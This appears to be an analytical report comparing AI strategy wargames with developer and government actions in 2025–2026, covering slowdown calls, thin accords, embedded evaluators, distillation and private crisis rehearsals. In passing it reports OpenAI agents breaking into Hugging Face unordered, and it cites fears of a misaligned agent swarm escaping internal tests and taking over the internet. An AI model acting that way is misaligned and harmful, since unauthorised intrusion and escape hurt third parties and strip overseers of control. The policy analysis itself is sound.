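A fair comparison between people and models would give both the same briefing, options and news between rounds, with a separate player for each party. It would include several human groups in every role, some made up of officials, to show how much people disagree with each other. If a model differs from a group of officials no more than another such group does, it would be a reasonable stand-in for officials in that game, though not necessarily in others.

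The strictest test of a game is to publish its predictions before the real decisions happen. This would also remove the main weakness in Green's studies, because nobody could write the list of options knowing the outcome. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes workshops in which subject experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance of escalation in specific hypothetical crises. Such estimates would be a natural comparison for the games' predictions.

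Suppose the games imply a 20% chance that a government will take a stake in a leading developer by a certain date, and the forecasters say 40%. A common way to score such predictions is to square the error, so a lower score is better. If the government does not act, the games score 0.04 and the forecasters 0.16. If it does, the scores are 0.64 and 0.36. One event would prove little, so the predictions would have to cover dozens of smaller decisions that come up often, such as whether a company delays a release or a government signs a joint declaration.

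## Does the games' picture match what developers and governments have done?

Comparing the games with the events of 2025 and 2026 is a weaker test than checking published forecasts would be, but it is still useful where the games came first. The latest *Intelligence Rising* game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied took place in July 2024. Five patterns recur across the games: companies side with their home state, rivals agree only to minimal terms, agreements lack verification, those who are behind copy or steal from the leaders, and states take control late.

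Someone could easily argue that rivals cooperate, or that they don't, by picking only the events that fit. On September 12, 2026, the heads of four competing American developers all backed slower progress, but four days earlier US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. One safeguard against this selective use of evidence is to state what would count against each pattern.

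| Pattern | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Companies side with their home state | A developer works with foreign governments or foreign rivals against its own government's wishes |
| Rivals agree only on thin terms | Rivals accept a limit that costs them something |
| Agreements lack verification | An outsider can check whether the parties comply |
| Laggards copy or steal from leaders | Laggards catch up mainly through their own work |
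| States take control late | A government takes control while the race is still wide open |

None of the events of 2025 and 2026 was an acute crisis like those in the games. The closest was OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody and did little economic damage, as Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Parties that expect to lose everything within months may behave quite differently from those that can wait.

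### From a call to slow down to a one-page accord

Pressure for a slowdown grew over the summer of 2026. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI and Anthropic backed a call for governments to create a coordinated way to slow risky jumps in capability. Both companies said they had held back development over safety concerns, and both resumed once they had new safeguards. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI development. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

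Amodei's essay followed on September 12. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He feared that within six to 12 months, a misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Under his three-step plan, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

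His rivals agreed the same day, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay came out. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, at 7 p.m. But each had his own ideas. Musk wanted developers to let competitors check their models for security risks before release, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Hassabis wanted an industry-wide body that would test models and could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became severe.

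President Trump opposed it. Within three days he had called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* On September 29, 17 days after the essay, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI) with six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

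### Companies and their home governments

Amodei's plan divides the world into the same two blocs as the games. Democratic countries and their companies would coordinate among themselves, then approach China. He also wants the US to keep its export controls, which limit China's supply of advanced chips. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, described the call as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Berkowitz saw no similar change of heart among Chinese developers.

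The pattern holds less well inside the United States. The heads of the leading developers asked for a slowdown that the US president opposed. Anthropic was also in dispute with the Department of Defense in 2026 over military use of its AI. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among ten companies that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with six countries including France and Canada. The US government did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

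Three American companies therefore joined foreign governments in a declaration that their own government did not join. But the declaration committed them to little, so signing it is weak evidence that they would side with France against Washington when the stakes were high. A pact between an American developer and a Chinese one would be much stronger evidence against the pattern, and none of these events is close to that.

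What governments and developers have done matches the games' division between the US and China, but conflicts with any game that treats the American government and its companies as one party. *Intelligence Rising* is closer to the record than most games because its American bloc was also the looser of the two, although its companies usually hid their actions from their government instead of disagreeing with it in public.

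Even where developers and governments have formed national blocs, law and geography may be the reason, rather than loyalty. An American company can't easily change sides, because its headquarters and most of its staff are subject to American law. In *Intelligence Rising*, the choice of teams similarly encouraged national blocs.

### Agreements with little in them

Three agreements of autumn 2026 show how much rivals were willing to promise.

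| Agreement | Who joined | What they agreed to do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement, September | The US and China | Discuss AI's risks and benefits, and set up a channel for reporting incidents | Any limit on development |
| White House accord, September | Trump and six companies | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, and meet regularly | Any limit on speed, legal force |
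| Paris Call, November | Six countries and ten companies | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents | Deadlines, common limits on risk |

The companies moved from an ambitious plan to a modest one that had more supporters. All four companies that endorsed pacing on September 12 signed the White House accord, as did Meta and Nvidia, but the accord left out the earlier plan's limits on the rate of progress. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and others attended the meeting without signing, because the accord was either too much for them or of too little interest.

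Rivals agreed more easily on measures that did not affect their positions in the race. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies called for collective action against AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their letter urged organizations such as hospitals and water plants to strengthen their defenses while they still had time, but did not require the signers to slow their own AI development.

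The agreement between the US and China is even weaker. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed only to talk. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the dialogue is for exchanging views, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes it the same way. This falls short of even the easiest of the levels of agreement with China that Amodei has described. That level would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A harder level would require tests before release, and the next would set a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. The highest level is a full pause, according to The New Indian Express.

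Amodei and Trump both mention the American lead over China, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. Amodei sees it as time the US can use for safety. He would like an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, but writes that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump putting the lead at a year to a year and a half, or perhaps more. If he is right, the US could slow down by the lower half of Amodei's range without China's help. A six-month lead would be too short even for that. But Trump wants to keep the lead, and said that the US "is not going to be putting on brakes".

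A column in The New Indian Express applies Roussel and colleagues' model to this disagreement. Amodei assumes that China would race if the US paused, and he plans to prevent this by restricting China's chips. The column argues that the laggard in the model stops racing when its fear of a catastrophe grows, and that restricting its chips does not increase that fear. By this reasoning, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents could do more to bring about a joint slowdown than export controls, and the incident channel would be a place to start.

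Even a thin agreement can help when a government does not know who is behind an attack. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, the players could not decide whether to threaten China or ask for its help until they knew who had attacked. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on a similar case, in which runaway AI agents break into Chinese or American infrastructure. Neither government has a clear way to assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. A working channel might provide one, if both sides can agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the talks in November as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But VOA's *Trump–Xi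 talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that he did not say whether the channel was already operating.

This pattern fits the record best of the five, though the causes differ from those in the games. Players of *Intelligence Rising* failed to agree on more because they started negotiating late and ran out of time. The American developers had no such deadline but faced an unwilling president and a legal problem. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may deter developers from cooperating on safety even when this would clearly do good. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination need government support for this reason. Altman thinks developers can start without an antitrust exemption. Cooperative game theory usually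 assumes that any group of parties may form a coalition, but a coalition of all the developers without the government might break the law.

The pauses before July are the best evidence against the games' picture. In *Intelligence Rising*, no team that had finished a top-level system delayed deploying it because of safety concerns, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both say they stopped work for a time. The companies paused during development, long before the end of any race, and had no agreement with each other to stop. The pauses may still show that real developers are more cautious than the players who represent them.

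### Verification without a limit to verify

The White House accord requires each company to have an outside auditor or evaluator check its safeguards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a single testing method. Each company's own board committee makes sure that any problems are fixed. Under the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, these steps could become law "over time". Until they do, a company that ignores its auditor may be embarrassed but will not be penalized.

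Developers have gone further on their own. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic gave six people from the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with four organizations, including METR. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays before publication, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

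This conflicts with the games, where teams rarely made audits a priority. Players also tend to sign a treaty and then find that they can't check it, whereas here the inspectors arrived before the developers had agreed on any limit. If rivals later agree on a speed limit, METR will already have people inside two of the companies bound by it.

Embedded evaluators still have two weaknesses. The first is that they have no serious government penalties behind them. David Karpf, a critic of the industry, argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because of such penalties. The second weakness is delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a slowdown holds only if competitors soon learn that a rival has sped up. Evaluators who mainly examine safety practices, and whose reports may be late or incomplete, may not give competitors that warning.

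The record between states fits the games closely. The New Indian Express compares a speed limit on self-improving AI to past arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which they could not detect. Later agreements capped missiles, which satellites can count. But a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, so the comparison is a little too pessimistic. Still, getting American evaluators into Chinese data centers, or the reverse, would be much harder than getting METR into Anthropic.

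### Copying the leader

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competitors.

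Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that in July talks Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. The two sides mainly disagree about how much it matters. One US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official has a reason to understate what Chinese engineers achieved by themselves, and people close to the companies have a reason to overstate it.

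The pattern fits in that some laggards probably do copy leaders. But copying is far more powerful in *Intelligence Rising*, where a successful hack gives the hacker the leader's research at once. Distillation copies a model's behavior without the research that produced it, and it cannot begin until the stronger model is available. By itself, distillation is more likely to keep a laggard close behind the leader than to put it ahead.

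In the games' more violent pattern, the second-placed bloc attacks the leader to stop it. None of these events fits that pattern, though a covert attack might stay secret for years. Neither of the notable attacks of 2026 was a state trying to cripple a rival's AI project. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. In South Korea, a hacker allegedly used DeepSeek and other Chinese models to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code to help find places to sell it.

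Companies also copy each other's safety measures, which rarely happens in the games. Altman promised embedded evaluators on the same day that Amodei did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he encourages this copying. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this works, but the spread of embedded evaluators is an example of it.

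### Have governments waited too long?

In the games, governments usually tried to take over a company only when the race was nearly finished. By late 2026, the US government had not tried to take one over. In August it set up a voluntary review that can give it up to 30 days of early access to new models. After the White House accord, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not say who would be on it or how it would work.

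There is too little evidence to judge whether the games' picture is right. Whether a government acts late depends on how much of the race is left, which nobody knows. A voluntary review in 2026 fits the games' pattern of late government action well if a system that settles the race is a year away, but if it is ten years away, the government still has plenty of time. The evidence is also consistent with a government that never takes control.

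In *Intelligence Rising*, governments wanted more control and companies resisted it, but in September 2026 company heads asked for regulation and the president refused. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. His former adviser David Sacks dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to get rules that serve its own interests.

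The companies' lobbying gives some support to that suspicion. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), New York legislator Alex Bores has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI responds that it is working on safeguards that no government yet requires, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. A company can sincerely want rules that slow everyone down and still oppose a rule that gives outsiders power over it. Opposition to outside power is closer to how companies behave in the games.

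### Actors who are missing from most games

A typical game gives each company one team with one set of aims, but in 2026 employees acted separately from their employers. Coxon resigned shortly before the chief executives' statements, and Jon Benton had left Anthropic about two weeks earlier, warning that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". The timing does not prove that either resignation changed anyone's mind, and Altman said OpenAI had already been discussing the issue for weeks. But a petition with more than 1,000 signatures matters to companies that compete for a small number of researchers. In a game, a second player on the company's team could represent the staff, who could leave or leak information.

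Anthropic and OpenAI treated investors differently. OpenAI postponed selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic went ahead in November, after warning potential buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown that preserved the order of the race would suit the leader, so the call is weaker evidence of willingness to lose ground than it would have been from a company that was behind. However, OpenAI and xAI also endorsed the call.

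A single government team cannot represent a legislature or court acting against a president's wishes. Members of Congress pressed for the House to stay in session to deal with AI, while Senator Bernie Sanders pushed for a pause and a ban on the most advanced systems. After Trump settled for a voluntary accord, Amodei outlined in his November essay a law that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits. A company that fails to persuade one branch of its government can try another. Also in November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop five developers from building more advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). If the nonprofits won, the companies would face a limit that neither the president nor Congress had imposed.

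Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a problem for any agreement among a few companies because they can't recall copies that people already have. If all six companies in the White House accord stopped work tomorrow, anyone could still use and modify the models already in circulation, including people who had removed the safeguards. Some politicians in both parties support a mandatory kill switch for advanced AI, but experts doubt that anyone could switch off every system. A game that gives each developer control over its own models until the end leaves out this loss of control.

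### How developers rehearse a crisis

Developers also run their own exercises. In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) reprints the article, and NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* summarizes it. The executives think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. It might begin if a swarm of agents escapes from a company's internal tests, or if someone finds a new way to misuse a model already on sale. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

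An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company's teams discuss and work through a range of scenarios, but said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Nobody has published who plays which role, what the rules are or what the players decided, so the exercises provide no evidence about which alliances would form.

The companies' exercises show which relationships they are worried about. According to Axios, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies can influence the laws that politicians turn to after a disaster. The planners expect Democrats to move quickly to restrict AI and to disagree among themselves about how. They also expect a slowdown to be painful in an economy that depends heavily on building AI infrastructure. The critical negotiations in these exercises are with a company's own national legislature, whereas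 in most of the games they are with rival companies and foreign governments.

Governments and developers seem to do much of their crisis rehearsal separately. Most of RAND's exercises have no company players, and the companies' own planning is private. In June 2024, however, a unit of the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran a tabletop exercise at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, with OpenAI and Nvidia among the participants. Participants told Axios that a cyberattack on an AI-enabled system would need a different response from an ordinary hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024).
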